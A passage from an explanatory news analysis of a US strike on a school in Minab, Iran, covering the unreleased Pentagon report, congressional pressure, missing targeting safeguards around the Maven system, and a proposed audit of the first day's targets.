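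Whichever is true, the delay has a practical drawback. Centcom restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, despite outside pressure. On 17 September the UN mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. In mid-October, officials reportedly planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by 26 October. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, while the Senate's draft would compel its release, according to The Straits Times. By late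 November, Massie had introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cite Minab, and the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as unfinished, according to Mehr News Agency.

### Missing safeguards and open questions

If the officials' accounts are accurate, several ordinary precautions appear to have been missing. The table lists each one with the fact needed to judge how much it mattered.

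| Missing precaution | What is still not public |
|---|---|
| A route from an analyst's doubt to the target database | Who read the 2019 note, and why later reviews changed nothing |
| A fresh check of old records before use | How many records carried warnings, and who bypassed them |
| A reviewer with a separate source | Whether vetting took place, and whether anyone opened a recent image |
| A shared understanding of what Maven checks | What the training and the screen led staff to expect |
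| A list no longer than reviewers can handle | How many minutes each target received |
| A civilian-harm review | Whether the team would have looked inside the compound |

None of these precautions required advanced technology, and any of the first three might have been enough alone. The easiest to adopt was probably a rule that no fixed site goes on a strike list until someone has compared its label with an image less than, say, a year old. It would have worked with or without Maven. The rule would also have to bind senior commanders, because if allowed to bypass a warning for speed, they would be most likely to do so on the first day of a war.

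The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. No report contradicts this opinion. Even if he is right, that person may not have had a real chance to refuse, which depends on what was on the screen and how long they had to decide.

Even the full report may not show whether Maven made such errors more or less common. The error rate can't be calculated from one known school among more than 1,000 targets, because nobody has published how many of the others were also wrong. The Pentagon could estimate the rate by drawing 100 of the first day's targets at random and comparing each record with images taken before the strike. At two hours per target, this would take 200 hours, or less than two days' work for twelve analysts.
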